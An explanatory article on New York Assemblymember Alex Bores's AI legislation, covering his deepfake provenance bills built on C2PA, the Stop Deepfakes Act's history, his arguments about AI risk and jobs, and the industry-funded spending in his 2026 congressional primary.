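# Alex Bores's AI bills in the New York Assembly beyond the RAISE Act

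## Who Alex Bores is and which AI bills Bores has sponsored

Alex Bores is a Democrat who represents the 73rd district, on the East Side of Manhattan, in the New York State Assembly, the lower house of the state's legislature. His best-known law, the RAISE Act, sets safety duties for developers of the most advanced AI models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. In the same 2025–2026 session, Bores was also prime sponsor of seven other AI bills. A prime sponsor introduces a bill and keeps control of it, though other members can add their names. Several of the seven bills concern deepfakes, which are audio, images or video that AI has made or altered to appear to show something that did not happen. The others cover AI training data, chatbots for minors, automated decisions about people, and responsibility for what AI systems do.

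### Career

Bores has a bachelor's degree from Cornell University and a master's in computer science from the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to Citizens Union's *Assembly District 73*, a voter guide to the 2022 election. City & State's *Meet the computer engineer-turned-lawmaker crafting New York's AI regulations* reported that he worked for four years at Palantir, a data analytics company with many government customers, and quit over its work for U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores gives that reason himself, but Bloomberg News later reported conflicting accounts of his departure, which he disputed. He then worked at smaller technology companies, and by 2022 he was also a Democratic district leader, a local party post.

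The Assembly seat opened that year because the incumbent, Dan Quart, did not run again. Bores beat four other candidates and took office in January 2023. He told City & State that during the campaign people often responded to his computer science degree with "So what?", and that nobody has said it to him since ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022.

In October 2025 Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. AI regulation became a central issue in the race and drew heavy outside spending on both sides. Bores lost the Democratic primary on June 23, 2026 to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member from the Upper West Side. Saltonstall and Seltz (2026), in *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race*, reported a count late that night of 39 percent to 35, a gap of about 4,300 votes. Lasher won the seat in November,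 according to Campbell (2026), in *Mamdani allies Valdez, Avila Chevalier win House seats for New York*. In September 2026 Bores and his former chief of staff, Anna Myers, launched Who Decides, a nonprofit that aims to bring together AI advocacy groups Democrats already trust. Gioino (2026), in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'*, reported that it had raised $10 million by its launch.

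Running for Congress meant giving up the Assembly seat, and Bores's current two-year term ends on December 31, 2026. The likely successor is Vanessa Aronson, a former public school teacher whom Bores endorsed. She was the only Democrat to file for the seat, in a district that Donald Trump lost by 53 points. In April, City & State's *Vanessa Aronson is walking right into the Assembly* (2026) treated her win as settled, though a Republican had also filed.

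### How a bill becomes law in New York

Most bills in Albany never get a final vote. The New York State Assembly's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* (2018) reports that of roughly 14,000 bills a year, the legislature acts on about 2,000 and the governor signs about 800, or around 6 percent of the total. Stalling in committee is therefore common, and by itself is weak evidence that anyone fought the bill.

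Under the New York State Assembly's *Rules of the Assembly of the State of New York 2025-2026* (2026), a member files a bill with a memorandum on its purpose and cost. The Speaker, whom the Assembly elects from its members to lead it, then refers the bill to a standing committee. Assembly bill numbers begin with A and Senate bill numbers begin with S. Each amended version ends in the next letter of the alphabet, starting with A, so A6540-E is the fifth revision of A6540.

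The committee can approve the bill, vote it down, hold it for further study or never take it up. Approval takes a majority of all the committee's members, so an absence has the same effect as a no vote. A sponsor can demand a committee vote on up to four bills a year, but only once per bill in a two-year term. The committee can still respond by voting to hold the bill.

Bores's deepfake bill, A6540, went first to the Committee on Science and Technology. Every bill is referred to a committee when it is introduced, so the referral does not indicate support. The committee has nine members, and five votes are enough to approve a bill, but approval there does not bring the bill to a vote of the whole house. A bill that carries a fine or another penalty goes next to the 22-member Codes Committee, which reviews only the penalty provisions. A bill that costs the state money goes to Ways and Means.

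The heading of an early version of the bill, the New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), includes the phrase "committee discharged", followed by an amendment and a return to the same committee. This is how the record shows a sponsor's revision, though it can be mistaken for a revolt against the committee. A forced discharge takes a majority of the entire Assembly.

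A bill that clears its committees late in the session also depends heavily on the Speaker. For most of the session, a bill that clears its committees goes onto the floor calendar at second reading and advances automatically to third reading, where it waits for a final vote. In roughly the last three weeks of the session, which usually ends in June, every newly approved bill goes instead to the Rules Committee. The Speaker chairs that committee, which can send a bill straight to the floor or hold it.

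A bill on third reading has been approved by the committees, but it may not be close to passing. The New York City Bar Association's *New York State Legislative Process* explains that a bill can stay at that stage indefinitely if nobody calls it up.

Both houses have to pass the same text, so sponsors usually arrange for a matching bill in the other chamber. If the Senate passes its version first, that version goes to an Assembly committee, while the Assembly's own bill may already be on the floor calendar. If the two are identical, the Assembly sponsor can move to substitute the Senate bill for the Assembly one, and a majority of the members present can approve the motion. The Assembly then votes on the Senate bill, and if it passes, it goes to the governor. An Assembly bill whose record stops at a substitution may therefore have become law under its Senate number.

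The governor can sign the bill or veto it, and two-thirds of both houses can override a veto. According to the New York State Assembly's *The Legislative Process and You* (2022), a bill also becomes law if the governor does nothing for ten days after receiving it. The governor can also agree to sign on condition that the legislature later passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that changes the first. This option has mattered a great deal for AI bills. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About "Chapter Amendments"* (2023) describes closed negotiations among the governor, the leaders of both houses and the bill's sponsors, which appear to produce an informal agreement rather than a binding one. Most chapter amendments pass between January and March. Some only fix a wrong cross-reference, but others remove much of what the legislature voted for while sparing the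 governor the headlines of a veto.

Hochul asked for changes to the RAISE Act as a condition of signing it, and the legislature enacted them in early 2026 as A9449, according to MultiState's *New York AI Policy Overview*. Bores also sponsored A9449, as the original sponsor typically carries the amendment. The text that both houses of the New York legislature pass in June can therefore differ a good deal from the law the following spring.

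Bills from the first year of a term carry over into the second. Those in committee go back to committee, and those on third reading generally return to third reading. The rules do not carry bills over into the next term. A bill from 2025–2026 that neither house took to a final vote lapses when the term ends, and someone must reintroduce it under a new number. Members and members-elect have been able to file bills for the 2027 session since November 15, 2026. Bores will not be in the Assembly that session, so any of his unfinished AI bills needs another Assembly sponsor.

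### Three questions for sorting AI bills

In the 2025 interview with City & State, Bores said he sorts AI legislation by whether it is optimistic or pessimistic about AI, whether it deals with near-term effects or long-term risks, and whether it covers AI in general or one particular use. He thinks most AI bills in state legislatures are pessimistic and near-term, and differ mainly in whether they are general or specific.

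Bores classified A768, the New York Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Act, as near-term and general. The bill would set baseline protections where an AI system makes consequential decisions, which are those with large effects on a person, such as decisions about jobs, loans or housing. It draws on a 2024 Colorado law. Bores would not quite pick a side on the outlook for AI. He said the premise is not that AI is bad but that "we need some guardrails."

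The RAISE Act is at the long-term end, and so is a proposal to make AI companies strictly liable, meaning legally responsible for harm even without proof that they were careless. Bores presented these as two ways to reach the same goal. Under the RAISE Act, the state tells developers which safety steps to take, while strict liability lets companies choose their own steps but gives them a financial reason to be careful, since they must pay if something goes wrong.

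A10379, which came after the interview, would bar "artificial intelligence companions" from using features considered unsafe for minors, according to its official summary. The term generally means chatbots that simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user. The bill addresses a near-term concern about one use of AI.

The bills on provenance data, which is attached to a file and records where it came from and how it was edited, fit less neatly. They respond to a near-term harm, but they are perhaps the most optimistic bills on his list, because Bores described the approach as proving what is true instead of trying to detect what is false.

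Time scale and scope distinguish bills more clearly than outlook does in this scheme. Nearly any rule that restrains a technology looks pessimistic to the people it restrains, while its sponsor can nearly always describe it as a way to keep the benefits. The answers are also little help in predicting whether a bill will pass. A768 was in committee when Bores gave the interview, and he expected a rival consumer bill from State Senator Kristen Gonzalez to move faster, although both bills dealt with the same broad problem.

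### The bills

AI is a small part of what Bores has introduced. The New York State Assembly's *Sponsored Legislation* lists more than eighty bills with Bores as prime sponsor for 2025–2026, on subjects that run from wheelchair repair to the import of live bait fish. Apart from A9449, the amendment to the RAISE Act, these are the bills on AI and on digital likenesses and provenance:

| Bill | Subject | Progress |
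|---|---|---|
| A768 | Consumer protection where AI makes consequential decisions | In committee in 2025 |
| A3924 | Privacy rights involving digitization | Not law at the end of 2025 |
| A6540 | Stop Deepfakes Act: provenance data on AI-made or AI-altered content | Third reading in the Assembly; matching bill passed the Senate in June 2026 |
| A6578 | Disclosure of the data used to train AI | Not law at the end of 2025 |
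| A8523 | Provenance data in certain political communications | Not law at the end of 2025 |
| A8833 | Understanding Artificial Intelligence Responsibility Act | Not law at the end of 2025 |
| A10379 | AI companions and features unsafe for minors | Introduced in 2026 |

MultiState's history of New York AI laws through 2025 includes none of the six bills that Bores introduced that year, but it does include laws on related subjects that passed through other bills. In 2025, for example, the state added digital replicas to its right of publicity law, which covers the use of a person's name and likeness. This overlaps with an aim Bores gave City & State for one of his own bills.

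A6540 has the clearest record of progress. The latest text of the New York State Legislature's *Stop Deepfakes Act* shows that the bill was amended and kept its place on third reading. The matching Senate bill, S6954-B, had passed by June 4, 2026, when *Sen. Gounardes' Stop Deepfakes Act Passes State Senate* (Office of State Senator Andrew Gounardes, 2026) announced the vote. The Assembly then still had to substitute the Senate bill for A6540 and pass it before it could go to the governor.

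## How Bores explains AI risk, and what opponents answer

Bores's case for regulating AI starts from his view that AI is very capable. In March 2025 he told City & State that AI is a bit like a ball of uranium, which can go into a bomb or into a reactor that powers thousands of homes. He said people want basic safety standards for something like that so they get the benefits without the harm. Zeballos-Roig (2025), in *AI is coming for jobs*, reported a more specific version of his argument, that the same abilities that could help cure a disease could also help someone design a bioweapon.

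This argument is harder to dismiss than a plain warning because it relies on the industry's own claim that AI is powerful. A developer that promises new medicines from its models can't easily tell legislators that the same models are too weak to be dangerous. Someone who thinks AI is overrated can reject both the promised benefits and the danger, but most of the investors who oppose Bores don't think AI is overrated.

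Bores admits that the comparison is imperfect, and opponents could use it against him. Many supporters of nuclear power blame safety rules for making reactors so expensive that the United States stopped building them for decades. If they are right, uranium is also an example of regulation that deprived the public of most of the benefit.

### Competition and speed

In *The RAISE Act*, a spring 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Bores said that most people in the field are good actors, and that the leading companies had already promised the Biden administration most of what the RAISE Act would require. He worries that competition could weaken those promises. A company that believes it is two months behind a rival may skip a test, which gives its rivals a reason to do the same. A law that binds all of them removes the advantage of skipping tests.

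Bores cites as precedents the tobacco companies that knew cigarettes caused cancer and the oil companies that knew about climate change, all of which publicly denied what they knew. He said at the time that under the RAISE Act, a company should not release a model if its own testing pointed to a serious risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 or more deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The weak point is that this rule relies on a company's own testing, and a company that doesn't want to find risks can test less.

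He also thinks that AI changes faster than legislatures act. He told City & State that rules written today may need to be different in six years, six months or maybe six weeks. He therefore wants bills to be narrow and easy to revise. He told Zeballos-Roig that he did not want Congress to pass one giant AI bill, because AI in classrooms, deepfakes before an election and Chinese cyberattacks on federal agencies are different problems. In New York, he planned to use chapter amendments to keep a law current. He offered to replace the RAISE Act's definition of a frontier model (one of the most advanced AI models) if industry and academics could agree on a better one.

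However, each narrow bill has to get through committee in Albany separately, and most of Bores's AI bills never made it through.

### Rules that companies can follow

Bores says he knows from his years in the technology industry that some laws are impossible to comply with as written. He therefore sent drafts of the RAISE Act to all the major AI companies, and told The Cognitive Revolution that he had incorporated probably 90 percent of their suggestions. He also prefers changing companies' incentives to telling them exactly what to do. His strict liability proposal is the clearest example, but the RAISE Act also leaves the choice of safety tests largely to the developers.

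In both spring 2025 interviews, Bores listed a third-party check of each company's safety plan among the main duties in the RAISE Act. That check would have helped address the problem of companies evaluating their own work. According to *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026), outside audits were among the provisions that most offended the industry, and they were removed before the legislature passed the bill in June 2025.

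So the consultation was real, and it led Bores to give up an audit requirement he wanted. Feasibility may not have been the reason, since companies may object to an audit that they could easily undergo. The concession also did not end the industry's opposition. Two months later, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It started with more than $100 million in commitments and later made Bores its first target.

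### From catastrophe to jobs

In spring 2025 Bores described himself as optimistic about AI in the short term and wary in the long term. He wanted government to use more of the existing tools. He had once spent four hours on hold with a government agency, and thought a chatbot could have answered his question and shortened the queue for people who needed a human.

Bores was more worried about jobs. He argued that past technological changes came far enough apart for a worker to retrain once and then stay in the new trade. But if AI replaces jobs every year or every six months, and learns new skills faster than people can, he said, the new job may disappear before the retraining ends. This was his answer to people who point out that past technologies created more jobs than they destroyed. He expected private-sector workers to be affected first, especially those without unions or professional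 licenses. He said that nobody had a real policy answer and he wanted to spend time on the question once the RAISE Act was through.

By December he was telling Zeballos-Roig that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be part of the solution. In April 2026 his campaign proposed an "AI dividend" to share AI companies' wealth with the public. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) noted that AI executives had floated similar ideas, and Bores said their response would show whether they meant it. In his own article, *AI Is Moving Fast*, Bores argues that AI companies built their wealth on the public's data, ideas and work, and that their executives openly aim to replace human labor. He writes that they may fail, but that the attempt is reason enough for government to act now.

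His tone toward the industry also changed. In spring 2025 he said that the labs "are not the enemy" and called the process very collaborative. A year later, a week before the primary, Bores (2026) wrote in *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign* that AI companies had invested in political machinery meant to keep anyone from holding them accountable. He also wrote, without giving a source, that tens of millions of workers face displacement.

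Bores was still making the argument about catastrophic risk in December 2025, but his emphasis had moved toward work and power. This happened while he was seeking votes in a Democratic primary and a super PAC was spending millions to defeat him. Either the primary or the super PAC's spending could explain the change. But his concern about jobs predated the campaign, and he said in 2025 that constituents often raised it.

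### One federal standard or many state laws

The main objection to Bores's bills is that states should not each write their own AI rules, because a company that operates nationally would have to track and satisfy as many as fifty sets of requirements. That burden is heaviest for small firms, which need much of the same legal advice as large ones but have less revenue to pay for it. Opponents add that the resulting delay helps China.

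President Trump adopted much of this case in an executive order on December 11, 2025. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports that the order calls state AI laws "cumbersome" and tells the Justice Department to challenge "onerous" ones that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order presents state regulation as an obstacle to winning a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and directs the attorney general to set up a task force for the lawsuits. Bloomberg Law's *Hochul, Trump Poised for Clash on AI Regulation* (2025) reports that Trump signed it hours after Hochul signed a New York law requiring advertisers to disclose AI-generated people in ads. Amazon and Microsoft had opposed that law, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had backed it.

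Congress can override state laws, which an executive order cannot repeal, and Bores's opponents have asked it to do so. Leading the Future told The New Republic that it stands for a "transparent, national AI framework". Its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, opposes state-level rules and has urged Congress to adopt a March 2026 White House framework that would override state AI laws, according to Common Dreams.

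Bores agrees that Congress should be setting the standard, but he told The Cognitive Revolution, "Come back to me when it is." He invited any member of Congress to take his bill and pass it nationally. He called the argument about a patchwork of state laws a smokescreen with some truth in it. He said it would carry more weight once Congress was doing something and at least one state had passed a law on frontier models, since until then a new state law would have nothing to conflict with.

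By that test, the objection is stronger now than when he answered it. New York has such a law. Congress still had not passed a federal law to replace it as of June 2026, when the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported that efforts to pass one had stalled, despite agreement in both parties that more rules were needed.

Bores's other answer is to make state laws match. He said that he and legislators working on frontier models in about six states shared a group text. He based A768, his bill on consequential decisions, on Colorado's law for the same reason. This approach had worked before with a bill to stop employers from claiming inventions that employees make on their own time. He copied California's version exactly, and the technology industry supported it even though it limited what companies could do. But legislators in several states can start from one text and still end up with different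 laws after amendments and a governor's demands, as with Hochul's changes to the RAISE Act.

Bores answers the concern that regulation will harm innovation by saying that the RAISE Act requires little beyond what the leading labs already do. The act mostly doesn't apply to small firms. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, estimated that it would cover around ten very well-funded companies. This is a good reply for the RAISE Act but a weaker one for A768, which covers the use of AI in decisions about people and could therefore affect many more businesses. The industry also sometimes resists rules that are easy to follow. Bores said that people would be shocked at the pushback he got for encouraging C2PA, an open standard for recording a file's origin that the industry itself developed.

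He describes his opponents less fairly. He told Gioino that the opposition to the RAISE Act was always a small part of Silicon Valley that wants no AI regulation at all, but Leading the Future has said that it supports rules to protect children and privacy. The practical dispute is about timing. Bores wants states to keep legislating until Congress acts, while his opponents want to restrict state legislation, some of them even before a national law exists.

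### The 2026 primary

Both sides took this dispute into the race for New York's 12th congressional district. AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), which compares the effort to the cryptocurrency industry's earlier spending. The total includes money from rival camps. Leading the Future's backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Public First Action, which favors regulation, received $20 million from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

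Leading the Future, which had pledged at least $10 million, spent more than $7.6 million against Bores, according to Gioino. Bores presented the race as a test of whether a candidate could survive that kind of attack, and his June article does not mention the larger sum spent on his side. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) reported that Public First Action and other groups that favor AI safety rules spent $19 million to support him. Total outside spending passed $40 million, the most in any House primary of the cycle.

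Each camp blamed the other for starting the fight, and Leading the Future blamed "Anthropic and its allies." In this race, the spending record supports the account from Bores's side. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had already spent $1.1 million against him when Public First Action put in its first $450,000 in February. But Adam Kovacevich, who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that Leading the Future was created because Anthropic had been backing state AI laws.

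Bores's rivals used this support against him. In a debate that Fortune (2026) covered, Micah Lasher said that Bores told voters about the AI company trying to defeat him but not about Anthropic and a cryptocurrency billionaire, who were paying to elect him. Earlier, in October 2025, while Hochul was deciding whether to sign the RAISE Act, Bores held a fundraiser for her re-election that brought in $250,000, much of it from software engineers. Ethics experts called the arrangement unusual. Bores said he had raised money for many colleagues.

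Bores's loss to Lasher is very weak evidence of what voters think of AI regulation, partly because Lasher also supports it, so people who wanted stricter rules could vote for either man. After winning, Lasher pledged to pursue much the same AI agenda and said he would not take cues from either company.

The ads also moved away from AI regulation. In its first ad, in December 2025, Leading the Future said that Bores would burden AI companies with rules and cause the state to lose jobs. By April the group was attacking his time at Palantir. One ad, played at the start of The Ezra Klein Show's *Why Are Palantir and OpenAI Scared of Alex Bores?* (2026), accuses him of building and selling technology for Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Bores says he refused to take on immigration work in the project he led. Joe Lonsdale, one of the super PAC's donors, co-founded Palantir. If the group had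 been confident that voters disliked AI regulation, it would probably have kept talking about it.

The AI groups supporting Bores outspent the one attacking him by more than two to one, so money does not easily explain the result either. Lasher had $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and observers expected him to win. AI was also a minor issue for most people. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranked it 29th of 39 issues by importance to US voters, although it had risen faster than any other.

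Polls are better evidence, and they favor Bores's position. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in early 2026, 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Bores usually cites a figure of 80 percent. Neither figure measures how many people would change their vote over the issue.

The spending may have been aimed at politicians more than voters. Kovacevich described Leading the Future's message as a warning that politicians who push AI regulation without the industry's input become targets. Bores is an odd example, given how much industry input he took. He had predicted that his defeat would scare other officials away from the issue, but there is little sign of that so far. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported after the midterms that a growing number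 of Democratic leaders saw AI regulation as a useful contrast with Trump.

### Who Decides

Polls show that most people want AI regulation, but few have settled views on what it should contain. Voters already have an "answer key" in their heads on Medicare, Bores told Gioino, but even the questions about AI are still open. His new nonprofit, Who Decides, is meant to help shape those questions before the 2028 presidential election.

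Who Decides is modeled on the coalition of 55 organizations that backed the RAISE Act. It plans to help advocacy groups develop their own AI agendas, and to find a minimum set of policies that all of them can support. It will work in 11 battleground states through organizations already active there, and it hopes to raise another $20 million in 2027. Bores says that it is not trying to outspend Leading the Future, though he wishes it could.

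Bores said that by the launch, seven major presidential candidates had been in touch since the primary. He said 16 members of Congress had also been in touch in the week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and drew new attention to AI safety in Washington. All of them were Democrats. Bores says he will talk to anyone, but a group built around organizations that Democrats trust may struggle to recruit Republicans, whose votes a federal AI law would probably need.

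## Labelling the origin of media to counter deepfakes

Bores's provenance bills start from the idea that it is easier to prove what is real than to detect what is fake (Pluribus News, *N.Y. lawmaker wants to watermark authentic content*, 2024). Detection software looks for flaws that AI generators leave behind, and the generators keep getting better. Bores called this a cat and mouse game in a public television interview (New York NOW, *How New York Plans to Tackle AI Image Manipulation*, 2024). A record of origin avoids this problem and can be attached to both genuine and AI-made media.

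Bores says the method works only once 90 to 95 percent of images and video carry such a record. He expects that people will then distrust anything without one. If only a small share of media had records, people could infer almost nothing from a missing one.

Even if 95 percent of genuine images carried a record of their origin, most images without one could still be genuine. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 images are deceptive fakes with no record, and that 95 percent of the other 990 have one. About 50 genuine images would also lack a record, so a missing record would raise the chance that an image is fake from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 6. That is a good reason to check the image, but not enough to dismiss it.

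### How C2PA works

Bores's bills rely on C2PA, the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Its backers include Adobe, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A record in this format is called a content credential, and software attaches it to a file in several steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI generator writes down what it did, including when it made the file and whether it used AI.
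2. The software computes a hash of the file's contents, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the contents even slightly. It puts the hash in the record, which ties the record to that file.
3. The software signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. An attached certificate identifies the signer, often the company behind the tool.
4. If someone edits the file in another program that supports C2PA, that program adds a new signed record that refers back to the old one.
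5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the file or the record in any other way.

A valid credential shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the scene in the picture is real. Someone could use a C2PA camera to photograph a fake on a screen and get a valid credential for the photograph.

Removing a credential is much easier than forging one. The credential is usually stored alongside the image as metadata, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. C2PA can therefore also use an invisible watermark in the image and a fingerprint, which is a compact description of what the image looks like. Software can use either to find the original credential in a database. Viewers typically see the credential by clicking an icon in the corner of the image.

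### The 2024 election law and the plan for 2025

New York already had a rule on election deepfakes, and Bores had led its passage. His first attempt, New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A7106B* (2023), would have required a disclaimer on any political communication made with AI, even if it wasn't misleading. That bill stayed in committee, and the state adopted a different rule in the April 2024 budget, according to AGORA's *New York A 8808, Part MM (Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Practices Act)* (2024).

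New York State Senate's *Political communication* contains the law, which covers "materially deceptive media", meaning realistic media that shows something that did not happen or significantly alters what did, whether or not the maker used AI. Anyone who knowingly distributes such media in a political communication must say that it has been manipulated, unless it is satire. The section sets no fine, but a candidate whose voice or likeness appears can ask a court to stop the distribution and award legal costs. The candidate must prove the deception by clear and convincing evidence.

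Legislators soon had to fix the law, and WENY's *New law seeks to clarify AI regulations for political communications* (2024) reported that they removed a requirement for publishers and broadcasters to display the disclaimer on ads they ran. Hochul signed the change on June 28, 2024, according to Open States' *S 9678* (2024).

The law's weakness is that it relies on people who are trying to deceive voters to disclose the deception. If they don't, the candidate has to go to court, perhaps days before an election. City & State's *It was a pretty good year for regulating AI in New York* reported in June 2026 that Bruce Blakeman, the Republican candidate for governor, had used AI heavily in his campaign messaging, possibly in violation of the law.

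For 2025, Bores planned four bills that would rely less on the honesty of whoever posts an image. They would require AI image generators to attach C2PA data, social media companies to preserve it, and government agencies to use it on their own media. Political campaigns would also have to use it, starting with statewide races. He was also considering a requirement that all cameras and smartphones sold in New York have C2PA built in, but did not plan to introduce it that year.

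Bores told Pluribus News, "I don't think anyone opposes this." He told New York NOW that Tech:NYC, a trade group representing most of the social media companies, had asked at a 2024 hearing for a requirement to preserve the data. But by the following spring he was complaining about the pushback.

### The Stop Deepfakes Act

A6540, the Stop Deepfakes Act, combines proposed rules for AI generators, platforms and government agencies. The latest text, A6540-E, dates from May 2026. It applies to synthetic content, meaning audio or visual content that a generative AI system has generated or materially modified. It does not cover AI-written text.

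If someone in Brooklyn asks an AI generator for a picture of a flooded subway station, the company that makes the generator must attach provenance data to the picture. The data must identify the picture as AI-made, name the company, and give the time, date and type of system used. Where technically feasible, it must also mark which parts AI generated. This duty applies to anyone who makes such a system publicly available to New Yorkers, including an individual who gives it away. It covers only systems created or modified after the act takes effect.

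A site that hosts AI models may not offer a generator that it knows leaves out provenance data, or deliberately prevent a generator's maker from adding that data. Cloud computing companies are exempt for any system they make available solely at someone else's direction.

When the user then posts the picture on a social network, the network may not delete or degrade the provenance data, and must display it in a form a reasonable person would understand. Someone scrolling past should be able to see that AI made the picture and which company's system the user chose. The same duties apply to search engines, file-sharing services and public messaging services that can reach more than 100 users at once. The bill calls all of these "large online platforms", although its definition sets no minimum number of users. Services designed mainly for private groups do not have to display the data.

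If the user posts a screenshot instead, the record will probably be lost. The act puts no duty on ordinary users, and it requires platforms to display the information only to the extent it is available.

State agencies must, where practicable, attach provenance data to all the audio, images and video they publish, including ordinary photographs. This is the only part of the act that requires provenance data on genuine media.

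The attorney general would enforce the act and could seek court orders and penalties of up to $25,000 per violation without proving that anyone was harmed. The bill doesn't specify how to count violations, so if a generator produced 1,000 unlabelled images, the maximum penalty could be $25,000 or $25 million.

### How the bill changed

In June 2025 the New York State Legislature had a version, A6540-C, that asked more of AI developers and less of platforms:

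| | A6540-C, June 2025 | A6540-E, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted methods | C2PA, or a later standard from an established body | C2PA or a substantially similar method, under an established body's standard |
| Cryptographic link to the file | Always | Whenever the medium permits it |
| Exemption for editing | Tools that can only change existing media, such as red-eye filters | Standard editing, and changes that do not substantially alter the input |
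| Marking the AI-made parts | Required | Required where technically feasible |
| Platforms covered | Social media | Social media, file sharing, mass messaging and search engines |
| Platform duties | Preserve the data | Preserve and display the data |

The editing exemption now depends on what a system did to a particular image rather than what the system can do, so a photograph does not need an AI label just because someone brightened it with a powerful tool. But removing a person from a photograph is arguably standard editing now, and it can change what the picture appears to show. The exemption for standard editing does not exclude changes in meaning, as the one for minor changes does.

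The display requirement is the largest addition for platforms. When the Senate passed the bill, the office of its Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, called it "light-touch" and described the platforms' duty as preserving metadata. That description fits the 2025 version better than the one the Senate had just approved. The announcement also said that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill, which would make it easier to tell human work from machine-made work.

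### One vote short, twice

According to FastDemocracy's *A 6540* (2025), the Committee on Science and Technology approved A6540 on May 6, 2025, and the Codes Committee sent it to the Rules Committee two weeks later. The Senate passed the matching bill, S6954-A, on June 12, as Open States' *S 6954* (2025) records. On June 17 the Assembly put the bill on third reading and substituted the Senate's version. The bill then needed only to pass the Assembly to reach the governor, but the Assembly did not pass it that year.

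The bill returned to third reading in January 2026, and Bores amended it that month and again on May 27. The Senate passed the new version, S6954-B, on June 4. The Assembly substituted it for A6540 the same day, so the bill again needed only an Assembly vote to go to the governor.

The Assembly probably never took that vote. City & State's June account of AI bills that passed both chambers includes two other bills Bores sponsored but not this one. The history of A6540 also showed no vote as of July 23, 2026, though that is not conclusive because any vote would be recorded under S6954-B. If there was no vote, industry pushback is only one possible reason.

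### Political ads and copies of a person

Bores put the rule for campaigns in a separate bill, A8523, the New York State Assembly's *Election Content Accountability Act* (2025). It would require campaigns for governor, lieutenant governor, attorney general and comptroller to attach provenance data to every communication that includes images or video, whether or not they used AI. Penalties would be up to $50,000 per violation, or $100,000 if the violation was intentional or grossly negligent.

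This bill best fits Bores's idea of proving what is real, but it is very limited. The requirement would start with the 2030 election cycle and expire on December 31, 2030, so it would in effect be a trial in one set of races. It would cover campaigns but not outside groups such as super PACs, and it would exclude radio ads and automated calls, where a cloned voice could do a lot of damage.

A8523 never left the Assembly's Election Law Committee. FastDemocracy's *A 8523* (2025) shows its last action there in January 2026. The matching Senate bill got further, reaching third reading in March, but the Senate sent it back to the Rules Committee on June 5, according to FastDemocracy's *S 7963* (2025).

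A3924 deals with a different harm, the commercial use of a digital copy of someone's face or voice. It followed a 2024 dispute between the actress Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI. TheWrap reported that she had declined to voice ChatGPT and had later accused OpenAI of releasing a voice too close to her own. OpenAI denied imitating her.

New York already bans the use of a living person's likeness or voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Violations are a misdemeanor, and the person can sue. The New York State Assembly's *Right to Your Own Image Act* (A3924, 2025) would specify that the ban includes a likeness or voice created or altered with AI or other software. The change is modest, since a court might well read the existing law that way. The bill also would not settle the hardest question in the Johansson dispute, which is whether a voice that merely resembles someone's counts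 as theirs.

The bill was still in the Judiciary Committee in early 2026, according to Smith & Moses' *Relates to privacy rights involving digitization*. By then it was less needed, because another bill had added digital replicas to the state's right of publicity law.

### Missing labels

People who want to deceive others can get around the Stop Deepfakes Act by taking a screenshot or by using a generator that never adds provenance data. They can also download some AI models, run them on their own computers and disable the labelling code. Foreign developers may ignore New York law. The rule for hosting sites would make non-compliant generators harder to find, but only where a site knows that a generator doesn't comply, and it would not affect copies people already have.

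The act could still help with misleading images from mainstream generators, whose users may not bother to remove a label. It would also stop platforms from discarding metadata when they process uploads. But it requires displayed labels to be permanent or "extraordinarily difficult to remove or modify", which looks unrealistic because anyone can crop a screenshot.

To counter determined deceivers, Bores is counting on people learning to distrust media without a record. That requires records on nearly all genuine media, but the act would require them only from state agencies. A mandate for cameras and smartphones, which he held back, would do far more to reach his target of 90 to 95 percent, though voluntary adoption might eventually reach it too. Until then, people would also distrust genuine media from older phones, such as a bystander's video of police misconduct, and those embarrassed by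 the video could cite the missing record to call it fake.

### Privacy

A detailed record of a file's history can also expose the person who made it. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, warned that provenance requirements could reveal sensitive personal information, Pluribus News reported. Bores shared the concern and promised to exclude such information.

The bill protects users' identities fairly well. Provenance data must not include personal information, or device details that someone could reasonably trace to a particular user, unless the user chooses to include them. The data still includes the time and the type of device or system, which could be enough to identify a whistleblower in a small workplace. The exclusion may also be awkward for platforms. They have to preserve personal details that a user chose to include, but a file may not show whether the user chose this or an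 app added the details automatically.

### Free speech and Hochul's veto

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Courts are generally more willing to accept a requirement to disclose plain facts about a product than a requirement to express an opinion. A label on an AI-made image states a fact, which makes the Stop Deepfakes Act easier to defend. But the act would also apply to films, art and satire, whose creators may have good reasons not to want a label.

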